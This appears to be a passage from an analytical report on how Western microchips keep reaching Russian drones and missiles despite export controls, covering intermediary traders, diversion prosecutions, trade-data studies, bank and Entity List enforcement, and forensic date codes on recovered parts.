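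Contracts are supposed to stop distributors from reselling chips to Russia. The German chipmaker Infineon puts a "No Russia" clause in its distribution agreements and prints the ban on every delivery note, and since 2024 the EU has required its exporters to include such a clause in contracts with foreign clients. But Infineon has no contract with its distributors' customers and can check on them only through the distributors. The Senate investigators found that none of AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments audited the export controls of all its distributors every year. Direct sales could be poorly documented too. When BIS asked Texas Instruments about a suspected diverter's purchases on its website, the company had only a ticked box in which the buyer denied being a military user.

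A distributor usually knows who its customer is and who that customer says will use the goods, but this may reveal little about where the goods end up. For example, the Austrian company ams-OSRAM told reporters that one of its motion sensors went to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024 and then to one in China, which it regarded as the end user. Its contracts prohibited military use. HUR later found the sensor in a Geran-2 drone, inside a servo drive, a motor that moves part of the drone. The Kyiv Independent's reporters think the sensor probably entered Russia as part of the Chinese-made servo drive, since the customs records they saw contain no shipments of ams-OSRAM products after early 2024. If so, the paperwork may have been truthful, because the Chinese company did use the sensor. To prevent the diversion, ams-OSRAM would have had to know who was buying its customer's motors.

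Manufacturers and Western governments usually lose control of chips when trading companies resell them. These traders have no agreement with the manufacturer, and local law in Hong Kong and mainland China does not enforce Western sanctions. The trader who exports to Russia knows the destination, because it appears on the invoice and shipping documents, but earlier traders may not. In January 2024 the Yusha Group, a fabric company in the Chinese province of Hubei, shipped 490 kilograms of antennas made by Taoglas to St Petersburg. Another Chinese seller described its Taoglas goods as "antennas for civilian use". Taoglas says that neither it nor its distributors ever sold to the companies named in the records.

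Some export documents are false. Austrian authorities are investigating a network that allegedly concealed sales to the Russian state arms group Rostec by forging end-user certificates, in which a buyer states who will use the goods. According to Duane Morris' *Austria* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, the goods were metalworking machines rather than chips and went mostly through Hong Kong and Turkey.

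Russian importers have much less to conceal. Quasar, which received the Yusha shipment, had been under US sanctions for a year. The EU had sanctioned the battery maker Rigel a year before it imported 450 kilograms of connectors made by TE Connectivity, another company based in Ireland. The Kyiv Independent received numerous offers when it tried to order American and European microchips in Russia on behalf of an arms manufacturer. Customs records generally end with the importer, so investigators usually have to infer the final sale to a weapons plant from the parts they find in weapons.

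Russia can also obtain parts that were sold to third countries before the 2022 controls. Taoglas traced an antenna in a Russian glide bomb to a batch of thousands that it had sold to a Chinese customer in 2017. Governments have little power over chips that were already in a Chinese warehouse when the controls began.

### Parallel imports

Russia also changed its law to make this trade easier. Before 2022 a brand owner could sue in Russia to stop others from importing its genuine goods, unless it had agreed to their sale within the Eurasian Economic Union. In March 2022 the government suspended that right for goods on an official list, which the industry ministry published in May. A law passed in June confirmed that importing listed goods did not infringe the owner's rights. These parallel imports, brought in without the brand owner's consent, were meant to replace supplies from companies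 that had left the country.

The change legalised imports of genuine goods only and had no effect on export-control law elsewhere. A Hong Kong trader still needed any US licence required to sell a chip to Moscow. The change probably made little practical difference for chips, since few Western chipmakers would have fought importers in Russian courts during the war. The main benefit was that Russian companies could trade openly. More than 20 of them imported Infineon products in 2024 without Infineon's consent, and Russian dealers advertise chips from all the main Western manufacturers on their websites.

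### The Brooklyn network

Some diverted chips are bought in the United States rather than from a distributor in Asia, as in one of the best-documented criminal cases. BIS's *Brooklyn Resident and Two Russian-Canadian Nationals Charged with Massive Sanctions Evasion* (2023) describes how Nikolay Goltsev, who lived in Montreal, took orders from Russian defence and technology companies for particular American parts. He contacted US manufacturers and distributors, typically under false names. He and Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, a Brooklyn resident, then bought the parts through two local companies, SH Brothers and SN Electronics.

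The sellers delivered to addresses in Brooklyn, so the sales appeared to be domestic. The two men then shipped the goods to front companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates, which sent them on to Russia. Some sellers asked questions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months for Multimillion-Dollar Export Control Scheme* quotes messages from February 2023 in which a co-defendant suggested telling one American company that the end user was Chinese, and Goltsev agreed. The company had asked about the buyer, as sellers are usually advised to do, but this does little good unless someone checks the answer.

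US officials detained one of the shipments at John F. Kennedy airport in November 2022. When the men noticed, they discussed how to avoid attention. They were still operating in February 2023, and federal agents did not arrest them until the end of October. By then SH Brothers had made more than 300 shipments worth over $7 million, an average of about $23,000 each.

BIS wrote in 2023 that parts with the same make, model and part number as those Goltsev shipped through Brooklyn had been found in Russian equipment, including Orlan-10 drones, Ka-52 helicopters and T-72B3 tanks. The match does not prove that these parts passed through Brooklyn, since other traders sell the same models. The Justice Department later claimed that some of the components Goltsev shipped were themselves in the captured equipment, but did not explain how it knew.

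Both men pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man and Canadian National Plead Guilty*. Goltsev was sentenced to 40 months in prison in January 2025. His wife, Kristina Puzyreva, had already been sentenced to 24 months for conspiring to launder the proceeds. The government seized about $1.68 million in all.

Despite the attention it received, the network supplied less than a tenth of one percent of the high priority goods that Russia imported in a year. German prosecutors allege a larger operation in Lübeck. Associated Press' *Germany detains 5 men accused of illegally exporting goods* (2026) reports that it allegedly made some 16,000 deliveries worth at least €30 million, using bogus customers inside and outside the EU, and that the final buyers included at least 24 Russian defence companies. The average delivery was worth less than €2,000, which helps explain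 how so many went unnoticed. The prosecutors have not disclosed what the goods were, and no court has ruled on the accusations against the arrested men.

### The roles of the main transit countries

Traders in mainland China resell Western chips, factories there build them into motors and engines for Russian drones, and Chinese manufacturers offer substitutes. Bosch, for example, made a spark plug in China in 2024 and sold it there, and it later reached Russia inside a Chinese engine. The Chinese government has rules against selling dual-use goods to military users. Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) reports that the Chinese antenna maker Harxon got around them by labelling exports as agricultural components, and that it openly admitted to working with the Alabuga plant.

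Hong Kong specialises in trading, and a company can register there within 48 hours. The city's government enforces only United Nations sanctions, and there are none over the invasion of Ukraine because Russia has a veto in the Security Council. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, identified 55 Hong Kong companies that sold Russia at least $55 million of Western high priority goods between January 2024 and February 2025. Thirty-eight percent of the companies were founded after the invasion, and eight were founded by Russian citizens. Some had share capital of as little as one Hong Kong dollar.

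The $55 million must be a small part of the trade. More than $20 million of it was networking equipment from a single seller. One chip trader alone, Woeroon, handled nearly $28 million of goods between 2022 and 2024 and remained unsanctioned, according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026).

Malaysia's main role in the chip trade is manufacturing. StateWatch's *At least 200m worth of microchips, military and dual-use equipment reached Russia* found more than 7,600 shipments of STMicroelectronics products from Hong Kong to Russia between March 2022 and February 2024, worth $80.2 million. The Swiss company had made the vast majority of these goods in Malaysia, China and Morocco. European customs officers could not have stopped them, because they never passed through Europe. There is much less public evidence of Malaysian traders selling chips directly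 to Russia, although Malaysia took over some of the trade in bearings and optical parts.

Turkey matters more for goods that leave Europe. De La Feld reports that more than a third of the European military-relevant goods still reaching Russia pass through it. Kyiv Post's *Germany Uncovers Sanctions-Evasion Scheme Supplying Russia* also describes Turkish intermediaries in the Lübeck case. But the Kyiv Independent found that only a small portion of the sanctioned components in its records came from Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kyrgyzstan, Thailand or India. Both findings can be true if most European-branded electronics ship from factories or warehouses in Asia, because going through Turkey would be a detour.

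The published cases in the Emirates mostly involve front companies and freight. The networking equipment that made up much of StateWatch's total belonged to a Hong Kong seller but travelled through a logistics company in the Emirates that was already under sanctions.

Central Asia's role was most visible early in the war. The four American chipmakers that the Senate investigators examined sold over 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, and nearly 12 times as many to Armenia, in the Caucasus. Sales to Kazakhstan could grow that much only because they started from a tiny base. The companies' sales to China and Hong Kong fell over the same period, but were so much larger that a diversion big enough to supply Russia's missile factories would not show up in the totals. The Kyiv Independent's small figure for Kyrgyzstan may be too low, because Russian records miss some trade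 within the Eurasian Economic Union.

### Re-export or substitution

Traders who buy goods in Europe and resell them in Russia may account for only a small part of the trade. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026), a paper from the Japanese research institute RIETI, tested for this resale, which Ito calls roundabout trade, using annual UN data for 2019 to 2024. Earlier studies looked separately at exports from the EU to a transit country and from there to Russia, but both could rise for unrelated reasons or in different products. Ito instead linked a country's imports of each product from the EU to its exports of the same product to Russia.

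In simplified form, he estimated this equation for each transit country:

ln(exports) = β₁ × ln(imports) + β₂ × ln(imports) × D + controls

The imports come from a given supplier and the exports go to a given buyer, both for the same six-digit customs code and year. D equals 1 when the supplier is the EU, the buyer is Russia, the product is under sanctions and the year is 2022 or later, and 0 otherwise. The regression controls for lasting differences between trading partners in each product, yearly changes in world trade in that product, and yearly changes in overall trade between partners. A positive β₂ means imports from the EU and exports to Russia became more closely linked once the sanctions began.

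Ito found that the sanctions cut direct EU exports of high priority goods to Russia by 93 percent. His estimates for the same goods in the transit countries look like this when converted to percentages:

| Country | Rise in exports to Russia | Rise in imports from the EU | Extra exports to Russia if imports from the EU double |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 74% | 26% | 2.2% |
| India | 388% | Not significant | 6.6% |
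| Turkey | 300% | Not significant | 5.5% |
| Kazakhstan | 77% (with Azerbaijan and Iran) | 17%, weak evidence (same group) | 1.6% |

Turkey's exports of these goods to Russia quadrupled, but its imports of them from the EU did not noticeably rise, and the two were only weakly linked. For example, if Turkey imported $100 million of a product from the EU and sold $10 million of it to Russia, an extra $1 million of imports would be associated with less than $8,000 of extra sales to Russia. For Azerbaijan, Ito found no link in high-priority goods. He concludes that Russia mostly switched to other suppliers and that evidence of re-export is "nuanced but limited".

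Even the small effects in the last column may be overestimates. Ito's equation includes D multiplied by imports but not D on its own, so any general jump in a country's sales of sanctioned goods to Russia can raise β₂, even if none of the goods came from Europe. The results fit that explanation, since β₂ is highest for India and Turkey, whose sales to Russia grew fastest.

The study is much weaker evidence against small diversions. A dealer could divert $1 million of the $100 million in chips that Turkey already imports without increasing those imports. Ito acknowledges that customs codes cannot fully distinguish re-exported goods from local products. He also did not test Hong Kong, the Emirates, Kyrgyzstan or Malaysia. An STMicroelectronics chip that goes from a Malaysian factory to a Hong Kong trader and then to Moscow is never an EU export, so it could not appear in his results. Nor could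 an American chip that never passed through Europe. Scheckenhofer and colleagues' estimate that at least 26 percent of pre-war EU exports still reached Russia through third countries is harder to reconcile with his conclusion, though they measure a share of trade and he measures how closely two flows move together.

The OCCRP investigation and Ito's paper can therefore both be right. Russia probably now spends most of the money that once went on European goods on products made by Chinese and other suppliers, while a small trade in Western components continues. That trade can be important to weapons makers even though it is barely visible in the statistics, as the five consignments of antennas illustrate.

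Chinese parts have also begun to replace Western ones inside Russian weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* compares a drone from 2026 with one recovered in Kyiv in February 2025 and finds Chinese replacements for some of the less important components, alongside newly made Western ones. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says that Russia could not build the Geran-2 without Western technology. That is doubtful for the satellite antennas, at least, because the Chinese company Harxon also makes them.

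## Enforcement against intermediaries, banks and chip makers

Western governments have pressured the traders who divert chips to Russia, the banks that handle the payments and the companies that make the chips. The traders are the easiest to replace, while banks and manufacturers have far more to lose.

### Banks

President Biden signed Executive Order 14114 in December 2023. It allows the US Treasury to penalise a foreign bank that handles significant transactions for Russia's arms industry. The Treasury can freeze the bank's US assets or stop American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for it. Foreign banks use these accounts to make payments in dollars, and few international banks could manage without them. The threat applies even if the transaction was in yuan or rupees, so a bank has to weigh the fees from one customer against its whole dollar business.

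India provides the best evidence that pressure on banks can work. In an average month of 2023, it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods, such as diodes, connectors and cameras. Risinger and colleagues find that these sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China sold more. In July, Wally Adeyemo, then deputy treasury secretary, allegedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a letter with a thinly veiled threat against banks that handled payments for sensitive goods. Sales fell to $7 million in September.

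The $130 million drop equals about a third of all the high priority goods that Russia's suppliers reported selling it in a typical month of early 2025. But the timing fits the warning only loosely, since sales in August, after the letter, were double those in June. Banks may have needed a few weeks to react, or traders may have hurried to complete their orders first. Or a few large orders may have ended. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat of secondary sanctions, and to a lesser extent to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade, though those efforts explain the surge better than the collapse. They also report similar warnings to Central Asian states, which changed their behaviour too.

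Other suppliers seem to have made up for only part of the loss. Malaysia's sales of tier 3.B goods, such as bearings and optical parts, also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's sales of high priority goods were still growing and reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which it has published figures. Even if all of Thailand's trade was new, it would have replaced only about a quarter of what India had stopped selling. China may have supplied some of the rest.

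The order had much less visible effect on China itself. If Chinese banks had begun to refuse payments, exporters would have needed slower and costlier ways to get paid, and would probably have charged Russia more. Yet the price premium did not jump, and Risinger and colleagues found the same when they compared China's prices for Russia with world prices. This is weak evidence, because payment agents' fees may never appear in customs values and banks may have taken some months to react. But trade volumes also suggest a small effect. China's direct sales fell only slightly over the following year, while India's had fallen by 95 percent in a month.

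China's size probably explains most of the difference. The US government could threaten Indian banks over a trade that hardly mattered to India. Cutting a major Chinese bank off from the dollar would also disrupt much American trade, so the threat is less believable. Chinese exporters can also turn to small local banks that do little business in dollars.

The EU's version of these penalties bans European companies from dealing with a named foreign bank. In April 2026 it banned dealings with four financial institutions outside Russia, for evading sanctions or for their links to Russia's payment-messaging system, according to UNITED24 Media's *EU adopts 20th sanctions package targeting Russia's energy sector*. Arendt's *EU adopts 21st package of restrictive measures against Russia* reports that the EU added four banks in Mongolia, Kyrgyzstan and India in July. The inclusion of an Indian bank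 suggests that the 2024 warning did not end the problem in India, although the bank may have been handling payments for something other than electronics.

Pressure on banks also encourages traders to avoid them, for example through netting, in which companies offset what they owe each other so that little money has to cross a border. The EU banned netting with Russia in April 2026, as EEAS's *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted* notes, but European law has little power over a Chinese exporter and a Russian importer who settle this way.

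### Traders

Adding a Hong Kong trader to the Entity List warns its suppliers, whose compliance departments should then refuse its orders, though it will not make the trader itself obey US law. The warning is most useful for obscure companies. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* cites a person familiar with the process who said American suppliers may not otherwise know what such companies do.

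BIS made 82 additions to the list in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, according to Miller & Chevalier. These counts include listings for all reasons, not only for supplying Russia. BIS then made no additions for more than a year. By June 2026 the gap was already the longest in over a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Luck compared the list to whack-a-mole, an arcade game in which the player has to keep hitting moles as they pop up.

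Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that an interagency committee had approved adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published their names. Several were Chinese companies that had supplied the Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said that it used the Entity List and many other tools "on a daily basis" against bad actors.

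The gap ended on 25 November 2026, when BIS added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS as citing a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced computing chips. The seven companies did not include the approved suppliers of Russian drones.

BIS also tried to stop listed companies from trading through subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The government suspended the rule that November, during trade negotiations with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule would help against established groups with several subsidiaries, but it would help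 less against the Hong Kong traders that sell chips to Russia, because a new company with share capital of one Hong Kong dollar can easily have an owner who is not listed.

The EU has continued to place organisations under tighter export controls. It added 60 in April 2026, including some in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and another 51 in July, 24 of them in Russia. Of the other 27, the European Commission counts 14 in China (including four in Hong Kong), four in Turkey, three in Kyrgyzstan and two each in India and Kazakhstan. The remaining two are presumably in the Emirates, which EEAS's *21st package of sanctions* also includes in its list of countries. Some of these companies had helped Russia get round the controls on microelectronics, machine tools and equipment for processing semiconductors.

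These numbers are small compared with the number of traders. OCCRP counted 178 companies through which parts from just 19 European manufacturers reached Russia. A listing also restricts only what European companies sell to the trader, so a trader that buys its chips from a dealer in Shenzhen can carry on much as before.

The EU's newest method is to ban exports of a product to a whole country, whichever company places the order. Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia* explains that the EU created this anti-circumvention tool in June 2023 but first used it in April 2026, when it banned exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan. The ban does not cover chips. Two campaign groups have asked the EU to extend it to all key high priority goods, according to Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026).

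The law firm Kinstellar points out that the Kyrgyz ban rests on an analysis of trade data, which the EU could repeat for other countries. This should work for other small economies, where a sudden jump in machine tool imports is easy to see, but not for China, whose imports are too large for such a jump to show. Risinger and colleagues find little evidence that coalition exporters moved their trade to Russia's customs union on a large scale, and where they do suspect such evasion, the goods most often went to Kazakhstan. The Kyrgyz ban may therefore close a fairly minor route.

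Even these measures were hard to agree on because EU sanctions need the consent of every member state. Objections from a reported six or more governments twice delayed the July package, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The EU adopts its 21st package of sanctions against Russia*.

### Manufacturers

In September 2023 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments what they were doing to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. A year later its majority staff, under the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, reported that some companies had done "the bare minimum required by law". All except AMD had been slow to answer outside investigators who were tracing parts from recovered weapons. Delay matters because a manufacturer can often identify the distributor that bought a batch, and that information is most useful while the distributor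 is still supplying the same customer.

The staff also found that all four companies had blocked sales to suspected diverters since the start of 2024, and argued that the companies could have done so earlier. The staff recommended that chip makers audit their export controls and all their distributors every year, answer tracing requests promptly and submit their compliance plans to BIS for comment.

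The Senate report compares chip makers with banks, which must watch for money laundering even though, according to the report, money is harder to follow than chips. The comparison is fair on effort, since banks have spent heavily on monitoring and chip makers have not. But money moves between accounts at regulated institutions that keep records, while chips leave no such trail once a trader has them.

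According to Albright and Faragasso's *Action from Semiconductor Companies is Long Overdue* (2024), manufacturers usually claim to check their distributors and customers adequately or, when pressed, say that nobody can expect them to control every reseller. Two companies responded similarly after Ukraine reported finding their parts in a drone it shot down in August 2026. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022 but did not explain how its diode got into the drone. STMicroelectronics described its compliance programme but did not address the part.

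Albright and Faragasso, of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, want governments to fine manufacturers even for inadvertent exports. They think a chip found in a downed drone is enough to show that the chip's manufacturer failed to control its sales. They cite the nuclear and missile industries, where the threat of such fines made suppliers vet their customers more carefully.

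Those industries sell specialised goods to a limited number of customers, while a large chip maker may sell a billion microcontrollers a year. If 100,000 of them reach Russia, that is one in ten thousand of its sales, and even a careful company could miss them. Some parts, like the Taoglas antenna from 2017, were sold before the controls existed, so finding one does not show that its maker was careless.

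Albright and Faragasso accept that proper checks are impossible with current distribution networks. They want companies to stop selling the most sensitive chips to Chinese firms, and preferably to stop making them in China, with public money to help pay for the move. Fines would then push manufacturers to rebuild their supply chains. This might well reduce leakage, but it would mean giving up a huge legitimate market to stop a very small part of the trade. China also makes many ordinary chips itself and would have a strong reason to replace Western ones.

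In December 2025 dozens of Ukrainian civilian victims of the war sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas, alleging that the companies had ignored signs that resellers were supplying Russia. Such claims are hard to prove. The markings on a chip from a wrecked missile can identify its maker and often its batch, but the plaintiffs must also connect that chip to a sale the company should have refused. The defendants can also argue that Russia would have bought the same part from someone else.

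Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian sanctions commissioner, wants manufacturers to be held responsible for their end users and governments to prosecute intermediaries. YAC News reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components in Russian weapons and have sent foreign governments 28 requests for legal assistance.

### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

BIS was short of resources before the change of administration in January 2025. In a second report, published in December 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS's funding had been mostly stagnant since 2010 while its responsibilities had grown greatly. Its main computer systems dated from 2006. It could not afford enough end-use checks, in which officers visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. It made few even in countries known for passing chips to Russia.

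The Senate staff also thought BIS had not used its powers. They thought its fines were too small and that it was too reluctant to charge companies with knowingly breaking the rules when they had failed to follow up clear warning signs. BIS left chip makers to design their own compliance programmes, with no compulsory elements or outside review.

Enforcement over Russia has since weakened. The Justice Department disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, its unit for Russian sanctions and export cases, on 5 February 2025. A table by the law firm Gibson Dunn, cited by YAC News, lists six corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, worth $5.6 million in total. Two of them also involved China. Not all enforcement over Russia concerns weapons parts. Akin's *New Updates for 03-Oct-2025* (2025) describes a $374,474 settlement from this period over a private jet that flew from the Maldives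 to Russia without a licence in March 2022.

BIS fined two companies far more over sales to China. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, and the design-software company Cadence $95 million. These fines were larger partly because the sales were larger. The Applied Materials fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions, and Russian procurement networks usually deal in much smaller sums. They also work mostly through foreign traders with no US assets for BIS to collect. Small fines are therefore poor evidence of how hard BIS tried to enforce the Russia controls, although the end of the task force and the unpublished listings suggest that Russia was a lower priority.

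BIS says enforcement became much tougher over the same period. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), his written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026, Kessler called penalties before the Trump administration "anemic" and said businesses had treated them as a cost of doing business. The Senate staff had made much the same complaint. By Kessler's figures, total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The testimony does not mention Russia. Besides Applied Materials and Cadence, its examples are a case against Bosch over sales to Huawei and the indictment of three people accused of diverting servers worth billions of dollars through Southeast Asia.

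At the hearing, members of Congress asked why there had been so few new rules and listings. Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026) describes Kessler as treating enforcement, rather than new rules or listings, as the main measure of success. For Russia, enforcement and listings are hard to separate, because BIS cannot usefully fine an unknown trader in Hong Kong, and listing the trader is one of the few things it can do.

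Kessler agreed that the agency was overstretched, saying its officers had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would increase positions from 299 to 669 and officers stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Money is not the only constraint, however. Publishing the names of companies that a committee has already approved costs almost nothing. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, also describe the departure of several long-serving officials and a slowdown in new regulations.

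### Weak effort or a limit of the tool

Some leakage reflects a lack of effort. The United States had the names of companies that supplied Russian drones but did not publish them, and the EU left its anti-circumvention tool unused for almost three years. Where governments did act, trade sometimes fell sharply, as with India and with the indirect trade in EU goods, which shrank during 2024 after the EU widened its bans and acted more strongly against evasion.

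If American listings had been holding back a large volume of trade, Russia's imports should have grown once the listings stopped in October 2025. The KSE figures are complete only up to that month, so they can't show whether this happened. China's exports of electrical equipment to Russia grew quickly in the first half of 2026, as one would expect if traders had become less afraid, but that category is too broad to settle the question.

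Stricter enforcement would also have carried risks. Reuters notes that China controls much of the supply of rare earth minerals, which American defence, car and chip companies need. If a government holds back from listing Chinese traders for this reason, it may be making a poor trade-off, but that is a choice about priorities that a larger budget for BIS would not change.

The effect of stronger enforcement would depend on the goods. Suppose Russia imports a million of one type of microcontroller each year and its missile factories need 100,000 of them. If enforcement cuts the supply by 80 percent, 200,000 still arrive. The state can supply the missile factories first and let makers of washing machines go without. Enforcement would look very successful in the trade figures, but missile production might not change at all. A bank or customs officer could also easily miss the few consignments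 that such a factory needs.

Machine tools are heavy and expensive, they require spare parts and servicing, and Russian arms factories need many of them, so pressure on banks and traders could probably reduce the supply considerably. However, China now makes most of the machines Russia buys and would have to yield to that pressure. For the ordinary chips in missiles and drones, even a determined campaign would be more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to stop production, unless the Chinese government decided to help enforce the controls.

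## What chips recovered from Russian weapons show

Customs codes are too broad to distinguish chips bound for a missile factory from those bound for an appliance maker, but recovered weapons provide some of the missing information. A circuit board from a downed drone shows which parts its builders obtained, and markings on those parts often show when they were made. If a Western chip on the board was made after the controls began, some leakage has almost certainly occurred.

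### From wreckage to a list of parts

Ukrainian soldiers recover the weapons and forensic institutes identify their components, according to NACP, the Ukrainian anti-corruption agency, which keeps a database of them. Examiners open each unit, such as the navigation receiver or the engine controller, and read the marks on every surviving chip. These usually include the maker's logo, a part number, and codes for the date and production batch. Examiners use the part number to find the manufacturer's data sheet, which explains what the chip does. Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian sanctions commissioner, says that Ukraine records every component it recovers from jet-powered drones, including serial numbers (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components*, 2026).

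HUR's War & Sanctions website lists the parts it has found, with the manufacturer and home country of each. On 2 March 2026 the site listed 5,534 foreign parts from 190 weapons, according to DroneXL (2026). TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones* reports a total of 5,816 parts from 202 weapons by early August. The total rises whenever HUR examines another weapon, so the extra 282 parts do not show that leakage increased.

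Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, does similar work independently. Its teams photograph the parts, enter the marks in a database and ask manufacturers who bought them, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report co-written with CAR. CAR has documented well over 12,000 components since the invasion and had sent more than 1,500 trace requests by April 2025. But it relies on the Ukrainian authorities for access and sees only some of the debris.

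### The baseline from 2022

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published the first large study, *Silicon Lifeline*, in August 2022. Its researchers spent months in Ukraine examining 27 Russian military systems, according to the BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort*. They found at least 450 different foreign-made components. American companies had apparently made 317 of these, or 70 percent, according to Euromaidan Press's *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Analog Devices and Texas Instruments together accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western parts, according to Euronews (2022).

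At least 80 of the 450 types were already under US export controls. Byrne (2024), who directs RUSI's open-source intelligence work, told a Senate subcommittee that Russia must have been evading those controls in recent decades, though exporters may have had licences for some of the parts.

Nearly everything in those weapons predated the 2022 controls, so the study could not test their effect. One Texas Instruments chip in a cruise missile was from 1988. The study is a useful record of what Russian designers chose when they could buy most commercial chips freely.

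### The weapons of 2026

Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered successor to the Geran-2, over the Kyiv region on 12 August 2026. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) lists 98 foreign parts in the drone, of which 76 were American, 10 Chinese, seven Taiwanese, three German, one Swiss and one Canadian. A Geran-5, a faster weapon shaped like a small cruise missile, came down in September and contained 115 foreign parts. Of these, 81 were American, 11 Chinese and 11 Taiwanese, and the rest were Japanese, German or Swiss.

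In November HUR published its examination of another version, the Geran-5 K5-K, which Russia had begun using in late September. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* that 52 of the 93 foreign components were American. According to TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms*, HUR also identified 140 parts in the Iskander-1000, an upgraded ballistic missile, and about a quarter of them were Russian.

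| Weapon | Foreign parts | American parts | American share of foreign parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-4 | 98 | 76 | 78% |
| Geran-5 | 115 | 81 | 70% |
| Geran-5 K5-K | 93 | 52 | 56% |
| Iskander-1000 | about 105 | 63 | about 60% |

The K5-K figure of 56 percent may understate the American share of the foreign parts. Militarnyi's *Range of Up to 1,000 km* (2026) gives 93 as the total number of listed items and describes only "a significant proportion" of them as foreign electronics. If some of the items are Russian, the American share is higher.

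American chips perform many of the central functions in these weapons. Both the Geran-4 and the Geran-5 have Texas Instruments processors on several circuit boards, and American parts also help control their engines and distribute power. In the Iskander-1000, only five of the 43 parts in a unit that processes flight data are Russian. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, traces 78 percent of the microelectronics in the Iskander's navigation system to the United States, according to B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*. But NAKO considers another missile, the Oreshnik, to be Russia's most domestically produced, so a figure for one weapon is weak evidence about the others.

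Counts for the same model can also differ widely. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 19 November that the Geran-4 had more than 46 foreign parts, according to h.ua's *Сибіга* (2026). Shumlianskyi published the figure of 98 the same day. Sybiha may have been describing a more badly damaged drone, or his experts may have counted each type of part only once. A lower count therefore does not show that Russia has found a way to use fewer foreign parts.

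### What the date codes prove

Manufacturers often mark a chip with a four-digit date code, two digits for the year and two for the week. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that a Vishay diode in the Geran-4 from August had the code 2607, for the seventh week of 2026, in mid-February. An STMicroelectronics microcontroller had the code 2606, for early February. The drone also contained timing chips from January, February and March with the markings of CTS, an American company.

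The March chip gives the shortest interval. The drone came down on 12 August, between 134 and 164 days after CTS made the chip, depending on the day in March. The chip took about five months at most to go from the factory through a series of dealers to a circuit board, then into a drone and over Ukraine. It did not exist before the war, so it cannot have come from a pre-war stockpile. Date codes usually record when the manufacturer packaged a chip, so the silicon inside may be older, but Russia could not have stockpiled the finished chip before then.

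Twelve of the drone's parts had readable date codes. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The other 86 parts could be any age, including pre-war. The codes therefore show that Russia is still getting new chips, but not that all its chips are new.

Other weapons show similar intervals. Ukrainian forces shot down the first known Geran-5 in January 2026, and Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* reports that one of the drone's CTS chips was from September 2025. CAR found an even shorter interval in an Iranian Shahed from April 2023, which contained a Chinese-made voltage converter about three months old.

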